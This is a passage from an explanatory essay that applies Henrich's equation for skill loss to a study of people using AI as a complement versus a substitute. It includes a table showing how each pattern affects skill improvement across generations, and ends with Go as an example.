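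Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, use Henrich's equation for the loss of skills to raise a related worry. AI makes a skill easier to copy, which lowers $\alpha$, but also makes everyone's results more alike, which lowers $\beta$. They compare people who take suggestions from AI and do the work themselves (complements) with people who let it do most of the work (substitutes). In their main example, complements cut $\alpha$ by 20% and $\beta$ by 5%, while substitutes cut both by half.

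Henrich's equation then gives these results for 5,000 learners and a skill with an $\alpha$ of 8 and a $\beta$ of 1:

| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the expert she copies | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.4 | +1.1 |
| Complement | −5.9 | +2.2 |
| Substitute | −3.7 | +0.5 |

A learner who uses AI as a substitute, letting it do the work, comes closest to the expert, so each person does best by using AI this way. But once everyone does, hardly anybody surpasses the expert, and the skill improves at less than a quarter of the rate it would if people used AI as a complement. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, substitute users were ahead at first, and complement users overtook them after 18 generations. But when people copied whoever was most skilled, substitute users took over the whole population. Complement users could win only if people lived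 in fairly closed groups, so that a group that kept its variety could outdo one that had lost it.

With these numbers people still improve, but slowly, because halving both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leaves their ratio the same. If substitutes cut $\beta$ by 60% instead, average skill would fall by about 0.4 per generation. So whether AI use slows or reverses human progress depends on which of the two falls further, and this probably varies from one skill to another. The model also leaves out AI's own discoveries, which could give people something better to copy than their best expert.

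Go is the closest thing to a test, and novelty increased there. But Go players have a reason to use AI as a complement that most people lack. A professional may study with a program all week, but she has to play her games without it.
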